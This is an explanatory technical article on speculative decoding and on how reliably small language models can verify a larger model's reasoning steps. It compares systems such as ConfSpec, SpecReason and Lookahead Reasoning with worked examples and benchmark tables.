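# Weak verifiers of a stronger model's reasoning steps: when small models' checks fail and what escalation costs

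## Reasoning steps, draft models and verifiers

Large language models solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning before they give an answer. A verifier takes a problem and some of that reasoning and returns a verdict, accept or reject, often with a score. The verifier may be a person, a program or another language model. A small model costs far less to run than a large one, which matters when there is a lot of reasoning to check, but it makes more mistakes, especially on hard problems. A common remedy is escalation, which keeps the small model's verdict when its score is high and sends the remaining cases to a more reliable verifier.

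Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from an engineering problem, that of making long reasoning faster.

### Why writing is slow and reading is fast

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the system draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run can start only after the previous one has finished, so generating K tokens takes K runs in sequence (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022, *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*).

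Each run is slow because of memory access rather than arithmetic. To produce a single token, the processor has to fetch essentially all of the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, from memory. According to Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, a modern accelerator serving one user spends most of such a run waiting for the weights. Reading existing text is faster because the input at every position is available in advance, so one pass over the weights serves all the positions together. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, found that scoring a short passage of several tokens takes about as long as writing one token. The gap also appears with longer passages. In a measurement from *Cassandra* (2026), a system with equal numbers of tokens to read and write spent 98% of its time writing.

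Reasoning models are slow largely because they produce a long chain of thought before the answer. *Cassandra* compares three such models with ordinary models of the same architecture on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions and finds that the reasoning models' output is roughly three to five times longer. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) puts ordinary chat replies at about 500 tokens and notes that reasoning traces can pass 10,000. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model that Chen and colleagues used, generated a token every 14.1 milliseconds. At that rate, 10,000 tokens take two minutes and 21 seconds.

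### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding replaces some of a large model's token-by-token generation with checking several drafted tokens at once. Leviathan and colleagues at Google and Chen and colleagues at DeepMind developed it independently. A small, fast draft model generates a few tokens ahead. The large target model, whose output the system is meant to reproduce, then processes them all in one run and computes its own probabilities at each position. A rule determines how many of the drafted tokens to keep.

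Write q(x) for the probability that the draft model gives to token x, and p(x) for the probability that the target model gives it. (Chen and colleagues use the two letters the other way round.) The system accepts a drafted token x with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

The system therefore always keeps a token if the target model gives it at least as much probability as the draft model does. If the draft model gives it more, the system keeps the token only some of the time. At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything drafted after it, then draws a replacement from the residual distribution, which is p(x) − q(x) where this is positive and zero elsewhere, rescaled to sum to one.

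Suppose both models are about to open a new sentence and only three words are possible.

| Word | Draft q | Target p | Chance of acceptance | Drafted and accepted | Added by resampling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thus | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hence | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The draft model proposes "Hence" 60% of the time, and the system keeps a third of those proposals, so it rejects 40% of all drafts. The residual is 0.3 for "So" and 0.1 for "Thus", so three quarters of the replacements are "So" and one quarter are "Thus". Together, the accepted drafts and the replacements match the target's own probabilities.

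The same thing happens for any pair of distributions, because a token x arrives by acceptance with probability min(p(x), q(x)) and by resampling with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)), and these always sum to p(x). A bad draft model slows the system but can't change the distribution of its output. Chordiya checked this on real models by comparing about 9,200 tokens from each method and found no detectable difference. The guarantee depends on drawing the replacement from the residual, but *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a popular shortcut that draws it straight from p. In the example, the shortcut would produce "Hence" 28% of the time instead of 20%, shifting the output towards the draft model's distribution.

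How much time this saves depends mostly on how closely the models agree. The chance of accepting a token is one minus the total variation distance between p and q, a standard result that *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) restates. Total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference between the two distributions, which is 0.4 in the example. If every token has the same chance α of acceptance and the draft model writes γ tokens ahead, one run of the target model yields on average (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α) tokens. This count includes the token that replaces a rejected one, or the bonus token that the target model adds when it accepts the whole draft. With α = 0.8 and γ = 5, the average is 3.69 tokens per run.

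Drafting takes time too, so measured gains are smaller. Leviathan and colleagues reported speedups of two to three times on an 11-billion-parameter model, and Chen and colleagues reported 1.9 to 2.5 times on Chinchilla. On a laptop, Chordiya's best configuration ran 1.61 times faster than the target model alone, but three of the five configurations ran slower than the target alone. Some were slower because the draft model was not fast enough relative to a small target, and others because the software processed positions one after another instead of in parallel.

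Lengthening the draft soon stops helping. With α = 0.8, a run of 50 tokens would be accepted in full about once in 70,000 attempts, and the average yield can't exceed 1/(1 − α), or five tokens per run, however long the draft is. In *Scaling Speculative Decoding with LOOKAHEAD REASONING*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) treat this as a limit that better hardware will not raise. In one of their profiles, the speedup stopped at 1.4 times.

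### From tokens to steps

In the example, the system rejected 40% of the drafts, although "So", "Thus" and "Hence" mean the same thing at the start of a sentence. These rejections are necessary to reproduce the target model's exact distribution, but they are mostly waste if the goal is the right answer to a mathematics problem. In *ConfSpec*, Liu and He (2026) criticize token-level checking of reasoning for this reason. "Since n² is even, n is even" and "n must be even, because its square is" differ from the first word, but the proof continues in the same way after either.

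Step-level speculative reasoning drafts and checks whole reasoning steps. A step is usually the text the model writes up to the next blank line. Liu and He use this convention, as do Fu and colleagues. The draft model proposes a step, and a verifier accepts or rejects it. If the verifier rejects the step, the system uses the target model's version instead.

In a direct test of this substitution, Fu and colleagues replaced more than half of the steps of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with equivalent steps from a much smaller one, and accuracy typically changed by no more than two percentage points. The steps had already been judged equivalent, so the result supports using good substitutes but doesn't show how reliably a small verifier can find them.

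A check has to take less time than the writing it replaces. In *SpecReason* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the target model reads the drafted step and emits a single score, which takes about as long as writing one or two tokens. Fu and colleagues, and later Liu and He, have the target model write its own version of each step for comparison. The large model still writes everything, but it saves time by working in parallel. Once the draft model has run several steps ahead, the target model can write its versions of all of them at the same time, each continuing from the drafted text before it. If the drafts pass, several steps take little longer than one.

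Checking steps instead of tokens gives up the exact guarantee. The token rule uses only two probabilities and a random number, whereas a step check requires a judgement about meaning, so the output matches the target model only "up to verification errors", as Liu and He put it. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Pan and colleagues think reasoning tolerates such errors, because the thinking text is not itself the answer and reasoning models often catch their own mistakes later, typically after a "Wait" or a "Hmm". Liu and He argue that the target model may recover from a bad step, but the small draft model usually can't. Its later drafts then go wrong and fail their checks, so a wrong acceptance eventually reduces speed as well as accuracy.

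*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) lends weight to the second view. It examines relaxed rules that keep any drafted token plausible enough under the target model. One such rule lowered accuracy by 0.38 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and by 6.67 points on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, compared with exact decoding at the same sampling settings. These rules check tokens rather than reasoning steps, but tests on easy problems alone could miss the same kind of loss in a step-level system.

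### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A verifier can err by accepting a bad step (a wrong acceptance) or rejecting a good one (a wrong rejection). Suppose a verifier checks 200 steps, 140 good and 60 bad.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should accept | 126 | 14 (wrong rejections) | 140 |
| Should reject | 12 (wrong acceptances) | 48 | 60 |

Each rate is a count divided by its row's total. The wrong rejection rate is 14 of 140 good steps, or 10%, and the wrong acceptance rate is 12 of 60 bad steps, or 20%. Overall accuracy is 87%, which doesn't show that the verifier's error rate is twice as high on bad steps as on good ones.

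The literature has several names for these quantities. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, report the true positive rate, the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts (90% here), and the true negative rate, the share of incorrect responses that it rejects (80%). The wrong rejection rate is one minus the true positive rate, and the wrong acceptance rate is one minus the true negative rate. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, call wrong acceptance a type-I error and wrong rejection a type-II error. Their setting has a weak verifier, which uses few resources but is fallible, and a strong verifier, which uses many more and whose judgments are correct by definition. A type-I error in this setting happens only when the system accepts a bad step without consulting the strong verifier. An escalated step can't count as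 an error of either type, so a system that escalates everything has error rates of zero but must use the strong verifier on every step.

None of these rates is the chance that an accepted step is bad, which also depends on the share of bad steps in the batch. In the table, that chance is 12 in 138, or about 9%. On a harder batch of 60 good steps and 140 bad ones, the same verifier with the same error rates would accept 54 good steps and 28 bad ones, so about a third of the accepted steps would be bad.

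The row labels also depend on the standard used to decide which steps the verifier should accept. Zhou and colleagues compare a solution's final answer with a known correct one. Kiyani and colleagues use the strong verifier's verdict, and Liu and He use the target model's decisions when they measure how well a small model checks steps. A wrong acceptance in *ConfSpec* is therefore a step that the larger model would reject, and such a step is often wrong but sometimes correct.

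### With a reference and without one

Small verifiers turn up in two situations that look alike and differ in what the verifier has in front of it.

In speculative reasoning like *ConfSpec*'s, the small model compares a drafted step with the target model's own version and judges whether the two are equivalent. It doesn't need to know how to solve the problem. The target model's step is the standard even when it is mistaken, because the system is only meant to do as well as the target model would alone. When the small model's confidence is low, the decision can go to the target model, which is already running and whose verdict is correct by construction.

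The other situation belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Here a weak evaluator judges a stronger model's reasoning with no better version to compare it with. Agreement with the stronger model can't show that the reasoning is correct, because that model wrote it. Zhou and colleagues reproduced part of this difficulty by giving verifiers problems with known answers but withholding the answers. They tested 15 models, each as both author and verifier, and found that verifiers missed more of a stronger author's errors. An evaluator can still report low confidence, but there may be no trustworthy stronger verifier to take over the decision.

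## What a step check asks: agreement, usefulness or correctness

Papers on step-level systems use "verification" for at least three different questions: whether the drafted step means the same as the target model's own, whether it is good enough to continue from, and whether it is correct. The answers usually agree on easy steps but differ when the target model makes a mistake.

Finding every real number x for which x² = 5x is enough to show the difference between agreement, usefulness and correctness. The answers are 0 and 5. Suppose the target model's next step is "Move everything to one side and factor: x(x − 5) = 0."

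### Agreement with the target model

Liu and He offer one possible formal version of this question. Write h for the problem and the steps accepted so far, d for the draft model's next step, t for the target model's, and y for the output that follows. The two steps are equivalent if

P(y | h, d) ≈ P(y | h, t).

In words, continuing from d leads to much the same outputs, with much the same probabilities, as continuing from t.

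Whether two steps count as equivalent depends on what y includes. If y is only the final answer, then any step from which the model reliably reaches "0 and 5" is equivalent to the factoring step, even if it uses a different method or contains a mistake that the model always corrects. If y is all the text that follows, a step that uses a different method fails the test, because the next few lines would be different. Liu and He's definition refers to "future outputs", which could mean either. The choice makes little difference in practice, because estimating either distribution would mean generating many continuations from each step, which is far more text than the check is supposed to save. Working systems compare the two steps themselves instead.

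In Fu and colleagues' Lookahead Reasoning, the draft model writes up to six steps ahead by default, and an external judge compares them in order with the target model's versions. The judge is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. It is told to decide whether the two steps convey "exactly the same meaning", including their logical structure and numerical results, and to reply "aligned" or "unaligned", choosing "unaligned" if the comparison is too hard. The system checks only the first letters of the reply, so each judgement takes a single run of the judge. The system keeps the draft steps before the first mismatch and replaces the mismatched step with the target model's version.

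The judge's prompt contains only the two steps. Without the problem or the earlier reasoning, the judge has almost no way to tell whether either step is correct, and it isn't asked to. In *ConfSpec*, the small model also receives the earlier reasoning, but it still judges whether the two steps are equivalent.

Fu and colleagues also tried a comparison that needs less compute, using an embedding model with only about 100 million parameters. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The system embeds both steps and accepts the draft if their similarity passes a threshold, set at 0.85 or 0.95. This method can miss a small difference that changes the mathematics, because steps such as "x = 0 or x = 5" and "x = 0 or x = −5" share nearly all their wording. Liu and He complain of the opposite error, in which the comparison rejects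 a sound step because it is worded differently. Raising the threshold makes the first error rarer but the second more common.

Both comparisons use a single sample of the target model's step. A model that factors on one run may use the quadratic formula on the next, so a draft can fail for differing from that sample even though the target model might well have written it. Fu and colleagues address this by having the draft model propose several alternatives at each position and accepting any that matches. This also gives the judge more chances to err. If it wrongly accepts one bad candidate in ten, and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of eight bad candidates 57% of the time.

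### Usefulness for the steps that follow

SpecReason checks a drafted step without generating the target model's version of it. As Pan and colleagues describe it, the system appends a prompt of about 70 tokens to the reasoning so far and has the target model rate the step's usefulness with a single digit from 0 to 9. With a threshold of 7, the system keeps a step that scores 7 or more. Otherwise it discards the step and has the target model write a replacement. The user can change the threshold, or have the target model write the first few steps itself, since these often set the plan for the whole solution.

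Pan and colleagues say that a higher threshold requires a closer match to the target model's wording. Fu and colleagues rightly object that a high quality score doesn't show that a step agrees with what the target model would have written. A step that solves x² = 5x by the quadratic formula could deserve a 9 even if the target model would have factored.

Pan and colleagues tested the target model's scores against those of Math-Shepherd, a process reward model (one trained to score individual reasoning steps). They sorted drafted steps from AIME problems into ten groups by Math-Shepherd's score and averaged the target model's scores in each group. These averages rose with Math-Shepherd's scores, most clearly among the low-scoring steps. This gives some support to the target model's scores, but group averages hide disagreements about single steps, and the comparison didn't include expert judgments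 of which steps were sound.

*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a process reward model as the judge itself. The model gives each drafted step a reward between 0 and 1. The system keeps the step if the reward is at least 0.7 and otherwise has the target model write one. It makes no attempt to reproduce the target model's output. If q(s) and p(s) are the probabilities that the draft model and the target model give to a step s, the system produces s with probability

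a(s)q(s) + νp(s),

where a(s) is 1 if the step's reward reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, and ν is the chance that a draft fails.

This mixture can do better than the target model alone. Suppose the draft model writes a high-reward step half the time and the target model does so 80% of the time. Half the drafts pass and the target model replaces the rest, so the system produces a high-reward step with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 90%. The paper also proves that, for a given limit on how often the target model is used, a cut-off on the reward gives the highest expected reward. In one test on MATH500, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter draft model paired with a 72-billion-parameter target model scored 88.0%, against 85.6% for the target model alone.

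These advantages are in reward, and they extend to correct reasoning only as far as the reward model tracks it. For open-ended writing prompts, the experimenters had no process reward model, so they used a model trained to score whole responses and did little tuning of the threshold. The system then won 18.9% of comparisons with a reference model's responses, while the target model alone won 24.5%. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* suggests that the acceptance rule could multiply the reward by p(s)/q(s) where rewards are noisy. This would restore some agreement with the target model, because a step would be less likely to pass if the target model assigns it a much lower probability than the draft model does.

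What a process reward model measures also depends on its training labels. Some labels come from people who mark each step right or wrong. Others come from having a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the known answer. A faulty step can score well under the second method if the model usually recovers from it.

Another weakness is that the standard procedure keeps the target model's replacement even if it scores badly, and every later step then builds on it. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point this out in *HeteroReason*, and their system can backtrack and try another line of reasoning when both models fail to produce a good step. They report that this raised average accuracy by up to 4.2%.

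### Correctness

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) defines a correctness check without reference to a target model. The verifier receives the problem and a sequence of steps, and returns "yes" if the last step is a valid inference from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming those steps are correct. To check a whole solution, one runs the verifier on the first step, then on the first two, and so on. The first "no" marks the first error. If an earlier step is wrong, the definition allows any verdict on the last one.

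A valid step can still be useless. For example, 2x² = 10x follows from x² = 5x but gets no closer to the answer. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their definition ignores progress, and note that this matters more for a mathematical proof than for a check that no action in a plan is unsafe.

Speculative systems tend to rely on signals that are only correlated with correctness. In *From Tokens to Steps* (2026), the system accepts a step if the draft model gave its tokens high probability and if the model's attention, which it uses to draw on earlier text, traces them back to the problem or to accepted steps. A step could pass both tests and still be wrong. Given x² = 5x, a small model might well write "Divide both sides by x, so x = 5" with confidence, and the step draws only on the problem, but it misses the solution x = 0.

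### Four drafts of one step

That faulty step is useful for comparing the judges. Consider four drafts for x² = 5x:

- **Paraphrase.** The draft model writes "Subtract 5x to get x² − 5x = 0, so x(x − 5) = 0."
- **Another route.** It writes "x = 0 works. If x isn't 0, divide by x to get x = 5."
- **Shared error.** It writes "Divide both sides by x, so x = 5", which loses the solution 0. This time the target model doesn't factor either. It cancels x and makes the same mistake, and neither model notices later.
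- **Repaired error.** The draft model writes the same faulty sentence, but the target model factors correctly. If the faulty step stayed, a later one would add "Wait, x could also be 0."

The table shows the verdict each procedure should return if its model performs its task correctly. Real models will sometimes return a different verdict.

| Draft | Correct? | Lookahead Reasoning's judge | Embedding comparison | SpecReason's score | Process reward model |
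|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Yes | Accept | Accept, unless the wording differs too much | Accept | Accept |
| Another route | Yes | Reject | Probably reject | Accept | Accept |
| Shared error | No | Accept | Probably accept | Probably accept | Reject, if it detects the lost solution |
| Repaired error | No | Reject | Probably reject | Uncertain | Depends on its training labels |

The drafts in the last two rows are identical and wrong. Lookahead Reasoning's judge accepts the draft in one row and rejects it in the other because the target model's step has changed. Even a perfect judge of agreement would accept every error that the two models share. This isn't a defect in a system meant only to match the target model, but when both models have cancelled x, their agreement doesn't show whether the answer is right.

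SpecReason's score may not catch a shared error either. The target model might detect the lost solution when it rates the step, but this is unlikely if it would cancel x itself. A separately trained reward model has a better chance, unless its training left it prone to the same error.

Rejecting the other route takes some time but doesn't reduce accuracy, because the target model's factoring step replaces it. The repaired error is harder to judge. A judge of usefulness has to decide before the repair exists, so it must predict whether a later step will fix the error. Under Balcan and colleagues' definition, the solution fails at the division even if it ends with both correct answers, so no prediction is needed.

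### Is checking easier than writing?

The case for using a small verifier rests on an asymmetry between writing a step and checking one. Liu and He's version of the argument has four premises:

1. Writing a step means choosing among an enormous number of possible texts, whereas checking one means choosing between "accept" and "reject".
2. Choosing between two verdicts takes less ability than writing the step.
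3. Most steps are routine arithmetic or small logical moves, and only a few need close scrutiny.
4. The small model's confidence shows which steps are which.

They conclude that the small model can settle most checks by itself and leave the doubtful ones to the target model. Their experiment directly tests the premise about confidence.

It is doubtful that a task requires less ability just because it has fewer possible answers. "Is 8,633 prime?" has only two, but finding the right one by hand takes a while. Confirming that 8,633 = 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. The second task is easier because the claim includes the factors needed to check it, while many claims in a chain of reasoning come without such evidence.

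In the algebra problem, a verifier can confirm that 5 is a solution by putting it into the equation, which gives 25 = 25. The claim that 5 is the *only* solution passes the same test but is false. To reject it, the verifier has to find the other solution, 0, which means solving the equation. The main objection to the asymmetry is that a verifier often has to solve the problem itself to check someone else's solution. The same difficulty arises whenever a step claims that a list is complete or that no counterexample exists. It is worse for judgements of usefulness, because whether "try induction" will help depends on the rest of the proof.

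Checking individual steps partly solves the problem. Balcan and colleagues assume that each step's correctness can be judged locally, from the problem and the steps before it. A verifier can catch the faulty division this way without solving the equation, because it only needs the rule that one can't divide by x without ruling out x = 0. But the reasoning has to show the division. If the model just writes "Clearly the only solution is 5", the verifier has to solve the equation to check that step, and splitting the text at blank lines doesn't prevent such steps.

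Reliable step checks can greatly improve a model's accuracy on long solutions. A model that gets each next step right 80% of the time will complete a 20-step solution without error about 1.2% of the time. With a perfect verifier and up to five attempts at each step, it will succeed 99.4% of the time. Balcan and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for verifiers that learn from an expert's corrections. The result requires that every correct partial solution the model produces can be continued to a full one, so the expert has to judge progress as well as logic. It also assumes that at least one of the verifiers the learner can choose from always agrees with the expert. It does not establish whether a small language model could be that verifier.

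The asymmetry is most plausible for agreement, since the target model has already done the solving and the small model only has to compare. Some comparisons still take mathematics, and a verifier that can't complete the square may not recognize that "x² − 5x = 0" and "(x − 5/2)² = 25/4" are the same equation. Liu and He concede that a judgement of equivalence isn't a logical proof and can fail on subtle steps. They cite Zhou and colleagues to support the claim that judging equivalence is easier than writing, but Zhou's verifiers judged whether whole solutions were correct, with no reference version, which is a different and usually harder task.

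## Letting the small model check: the ConfSpec experiment

To see how much ConfSpec depends on escalation, Liu and He tested a version without it, in which the draft model made the final decision on every step. With a 1.5-billion-parameter draft model, that version lost about a fifth of its correct answers on the easier problems and nearly half on the hardest mathematics problems.

### One round of checking

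In each round, the draft model writes five steps, one after another. The target model then writes its own versions of all five in parallel. Next, the draft model reads the reasoning so far and both versions of the first step, and judges whether they are equivalent. It answers with one token, such as "Yes" or "No", and the probability the model gives that token is the confidence score. If the score reaches the confidence threshold, 0.9 by default, the draft model's verdict stands. Otherwise, the target model answers the same question and its verdict is final.

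The system checks the steps in order and stops at the first rejection. A round might go like this:

| Drafted step | Draft model's verdict | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.98 | Accepted |
| 2 | Yes | 0.71 | Escalated; the target model says "Yes", so accepted |
| 3 | Yes | 0.94 | Accepted |
| 4 | No | 0.96 | Rejected without escalation |
| 5 | None | None | Discarded unchecked |

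The system adds the first three steps to the solution. The threshold applies to rejections as well as acceptances, so the system acts on the "No" for the fourth step without a second check. Wrongly rejecting a step only loses time, whereas wrongly accepting one leaves the draft model's step in the solution. The system also discards the fifth step because it continued from the fourth.

Liu and He say that the target model writes the next step after a rejection. Their pseudocode differs slightly, calling the target model only when the first draft of a round fails. In this example, the draft model would therefore get another attempt at the fourth step, and the target model would write it only if that attempt failed too.

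The draft model never judges whether the target model's step is true. Suppose the target model writes 7 × 8 = 54 and the draft model writes 7 × 8 = 56. The right verdict in ConfSpec is "No", and the system discards the draft model's step even though it is correct.

### The draft model as the only verifier

The most detailed results are for a draft model with 1.5 billion parameters and a target model with 32 billion. Both belong to DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a family of smaller models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Liu and He tested the pair on AIME24 (the 2024 AIME), AMC23 (another mathematics competition), MATH500, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and HumanEval (programming tasks). They sampled 16 answers to every problem, each up to about 32,000 tokens long. The table gives accuracy in percent and, in the last column, the mean speedup over the target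 model alone.

| Who checks | AIME24 | AMC23 | MATH500 | GPQA | HumanEval | Mean | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model alone, no drafts | 68.5 | 94.2 | 92.4 | 61.7 | 93.1 | 82.0 | 1.00 |
| Draft model only | 35.9 | 73.9 | 81.9 | 43.0 | 69.7 | 60.9 | 2.17 |
| ConfSpec, threshold 0.8 | 49.4 | 83.0 | 90.6 | 56.1 | 84.1 | 72.6 | 1.83 |
| ConfSpec, threshold 0.9 | 68.8 | 94.5 | 92.4 | 60.6 | 91.3 | 81.5 | 1.68 |
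| ConfSpec, threshold 0.95 | 68.5 | 94.7 | 92.4 | 61.4 | 91.4 | 81.7 | 1.56 |
| Target model always | 68.8 | 94.8 | 92.4 | 61.5 | 91.4 | 81.8 | 1.42 |

When the draft model does all the checking, accuracy on AIME24 drops from 68.5% to 35.9%. Fu and colleagues found that the same draft model scores 28.5% when it solves the problems alone. Without escalation, the system is therefore only about seven points better than the draft model alone, even though a model 20 times larger has written a version of every step for comparison.

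Fu and colleagues also tried accepting 40% of the draft steps at random, with the same two models. This still gave 59.6% on AIME24, far above the 35.9% with the draft model as sole verifier. The draft model probably does worse because it accepts much more than 40% of the steps. Liu and He don't report its acceptance rate, but they say that it often takes invalid reasoning for correct, and its speedup of 2.34 on AIME24 also suggests a high rate.

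This result counts against the simple form of the asymmetry argument, in which choosing between two verdicts takes little ability. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the 7-billion-parameter judge kept AIME24 accuracy at 69.2%, against 70.8% for the target model alone, and a 32-billion-parameter judge did no better, at 69.0%. So a 7-billion-parameter model seems able to make the comparison, but this 1.5-billion-parameter one does not. Size may not be the whole explanation, because the 7-billion-parameter judge was trained to follow instructions, while the DeepSeek draft model was trained to reason at length and here has to answer in a single token.

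Escalation restores the lost accuracy, but only if the threshold is high enough. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 19 points on AIME24 and less than two on MATH500. Raising it again to 0.95 makes no clear difference to accuracy on any benchmark. The default of 0.9 is therefore just above a steep drop in accuracy, and Liu and He tried only three values, on the same benchmarks they use to report their results. For a different pair of models, 0.9 may not be high enough.

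Most of the speedup comes from drafting whole steps and running the target model in parallel, rather than from the small verifier. If the target model alone takes 100 seconds, these reduce the time to about 70 seconds, a speedup of 1.42, with the target model making every check. Accepting the draft model's confident verdicts reduces it further, to about 60 seconds. Gating at 0.9 thus saves about 15% of the running time compared with using the target model for every check, and between 12% and 18% on the individual benchmarks.

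The table gives little support to Liu and He's argument that wrong acceptances eventually slow the system down. The version that wrongly accepts the most steps is the fastest on all five benchmarks, so any such slowdown must be smaller here than the time saved by skipping the target model's checks.

Some of the smaller differences in the table mean little. AIME24 has only 30 problems, and ConfSpec's lead there over the target model alone is one or two of 480 sampled answers. Fu and colleagues' baseline for the same target model on the same problems is more than two points higher than Liu and He's. With that much variation, we can't tell whether thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95 perform differently from constant escalation, but the drop in accuracy without escalation is far too large to be explained this way.

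On HumanEval, ConfSpec scores 1.8 points below the target model, a partial exception to the claim that it matches that model. Constant escalation loses 1.7 points, so the small verifier is probably not the cause. Liu and He also say that the default threshold keeps 99.7% of the target model's accuracy. By the means in the table, it keeps 99.4% of the accuracy of the target model alone and 99.7% of the accuracy with constant escalation.

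In another ConfSpec test, the draft model proposed several candidates for each step, and the system kept the accepted candidate with the highest confidence. Four candidates raised mean accuracy from 81.5% to 82.0%, but the extra work slowed the system to 0.71 times the speed of the target model alone. When Fu and colleagues tried the same idea with eight candidates per step, their AIME24 score fell from 69.2% to 64.6% with the 7-billion-parameter judge and by less than two points with the 32-billion-parameter judge. ConfSpec may avoid this loss because it escalates doubtful candidates, but its test used at most four candidates per step.

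### ConfSpec and the rival judges

Liu and He ran the other step-level systems on the same hardware. SpecReason, in which the target model grades each draft from 0 to 9, did badly with the DeepSeek pair. With a passing grade of 7, its mean accuracy was 64.8% at 1.72 times the target model's speed. Raising the passing grade to 9 increased accuracy to 76.5% but made the system slightly slower than the target model alone. The embedding check, with a similarity threshold of 0.8, reached 78.2% at 1.39 times the target model's speed.

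Researchers often run a rival's method less well than its inventors do, but Liu and He's scores for SpecReason are close to those from an independent test. With the same two models on AIME24, Liu and He got 38.3% with a passing grade of 7 and 60.2% with a passing grade of 9, and Fu and colleagues got 37.9% and 58.3%.

Pan and colleagues, who built SpecReason, report the opposite, an improvement in accuracy of 0.4% to 9.0% over the target model. Much of the disagreement comes from the experiments' different length limits. Pan and colleagues stopped every answer at 8,192 tokens, and a large reasoning model often hasn't finished an AIME problem by then. Small models tend to write less, so a solution that includes many of their steps is more likely to reach an answer in time. In one of Pan and colleagues' comparisons, SpecReason's advantage on AIME fell from 16.2% with a limit of 4,096 tokens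 to 4.7% with 8,192. Liu and He allowed about four times as many, so writing less gave little advantage.

Pan and colleagues mostly used QwQ-32B as the target model, and they set a stricter passing grade for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model because it was worse at judging steps. A passing grade of 7 may therefore be too low for a fair test of SpecReason with the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. But even with a passing grade of 9, the highest available, SpecReason fell well short of the target model's accuracy.

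Lookahead Reasoning is a much closer rival, but its separate judge needs its own server process, while ConfSpec uses only models that are already running. The comparison is clearest for Liu and He's second pair, Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters:

| System (Qwen3 pair) | Mean accuracy (%) | Mean speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Target model alone | 86.3 | 1.00 |
| Lookahead Reasoning | 85.7 | 1.20 |
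| ConfSpec | 86.2 | 1.30 |
| Token-level speculative decoding | Same as target model | 1.37 |
| ConfSpec with token-level speculative decoding | Same as ConfSpec | 1.65 |

ConfSpec takes about 8% less time than Lookahead Reasoning and is at least as accurate. But ordinary token-level speculative decoding is faster than either, and it keeps the target model's exact output distribution. The version used here, prompt lookup decoding, doesn't need a draft model. It finds where the latest few tokens occurred earlier in the text and proposes the tokens that followed them. This suits long mathematical solutions, which repeat a lot of notation and phrasing. With the DeepSeek pair, however, ConfSpec was faster than prompt lookup decoding, with a speedup of 1.68 times against 1.45.

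The two methods can run together, since token-level speculation speeds up the writing inside each step. The combined speedup averaged 2.04, less than the 2.44 expected if the separate speedups of 1.68 and 1.45 multiplied, as Liu and He say they do. With Qwen3, it was 1.65 rather than the expected 1.78. Fu and colleagues point out that step-level and token-level speculation compete for the same parallel capacity, which may explain the shortfall.

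ConfSpec's headline speedup of "up to 2.24×" also seems to depend on this combination, because ConfSpec alone never exceeds 1.83× at its default threshold. Liu and He repeat the figure in the abstract of the July 2026 conference version, which adds Zane Cao as an author.

Qwen3's smaller gains probably have more to do with how often its drafts are accepted than with how long checking takes. Its draft model is a better verifier than DeepSeek's. It agrees with the target model more often and gives high confidence to 85% of its verdicts, compared with 61% for the DeepSeek draft model, so Qwen3 should have gained more if checking time were the main obstacle. But in Fu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3's drafts matched the target model's versions less often than DeepSeek's did on every benchmark, for example 50% against 63% on GSM8K. Checking a step quickly helps little if the step is then rejected.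 Liu and He likewise attribute the difference mainly to the draft model's ability and its alignment with the target, but they published no comparison of thresholds for Qwen3, so it is unknown how much time its small verifier saves.

### How well calibrated is the small model?

Liu and He describe small models as "surprisingly well-calibrated within their competence range" at checking steps. As evidence, they compared the draft model's verdicts on MATH500 with the target model's, which they counted as correct. The first three rows below are their figures, and the last is calculated from them.

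| | DeepSeek, 1.5 billion | Qwen3, 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all verdicts | 56% | 71% |
| Accuracy when confidence is at least 0.9 | 81% | 87% |
| Share of verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9 | 61% | 85% |
| Implied accuracy when confidence is below 0.9 | 17% | Less than zero |

The Qwen3 figures can't all be plain accuracies over one set of verdicts. If 85% of verdicts have high confidence and 87% of those are right, then correct high-confidence verdicts make up 74% of the set, which is more than the 71% reported for all verdicts. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy, because even with every figure rounded in the most favourable direction, correct high-confidence verdicts make up 73.1% of the set and the total is at most 71.5%.

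The DeepSeek figures are possible but very odd. For the total to be only 56%, the draft model's low-confidence verdicts would have to be right about 17% of the time. Because the question has only two answers, reversing all of those verdicts would make about 83% of them right.

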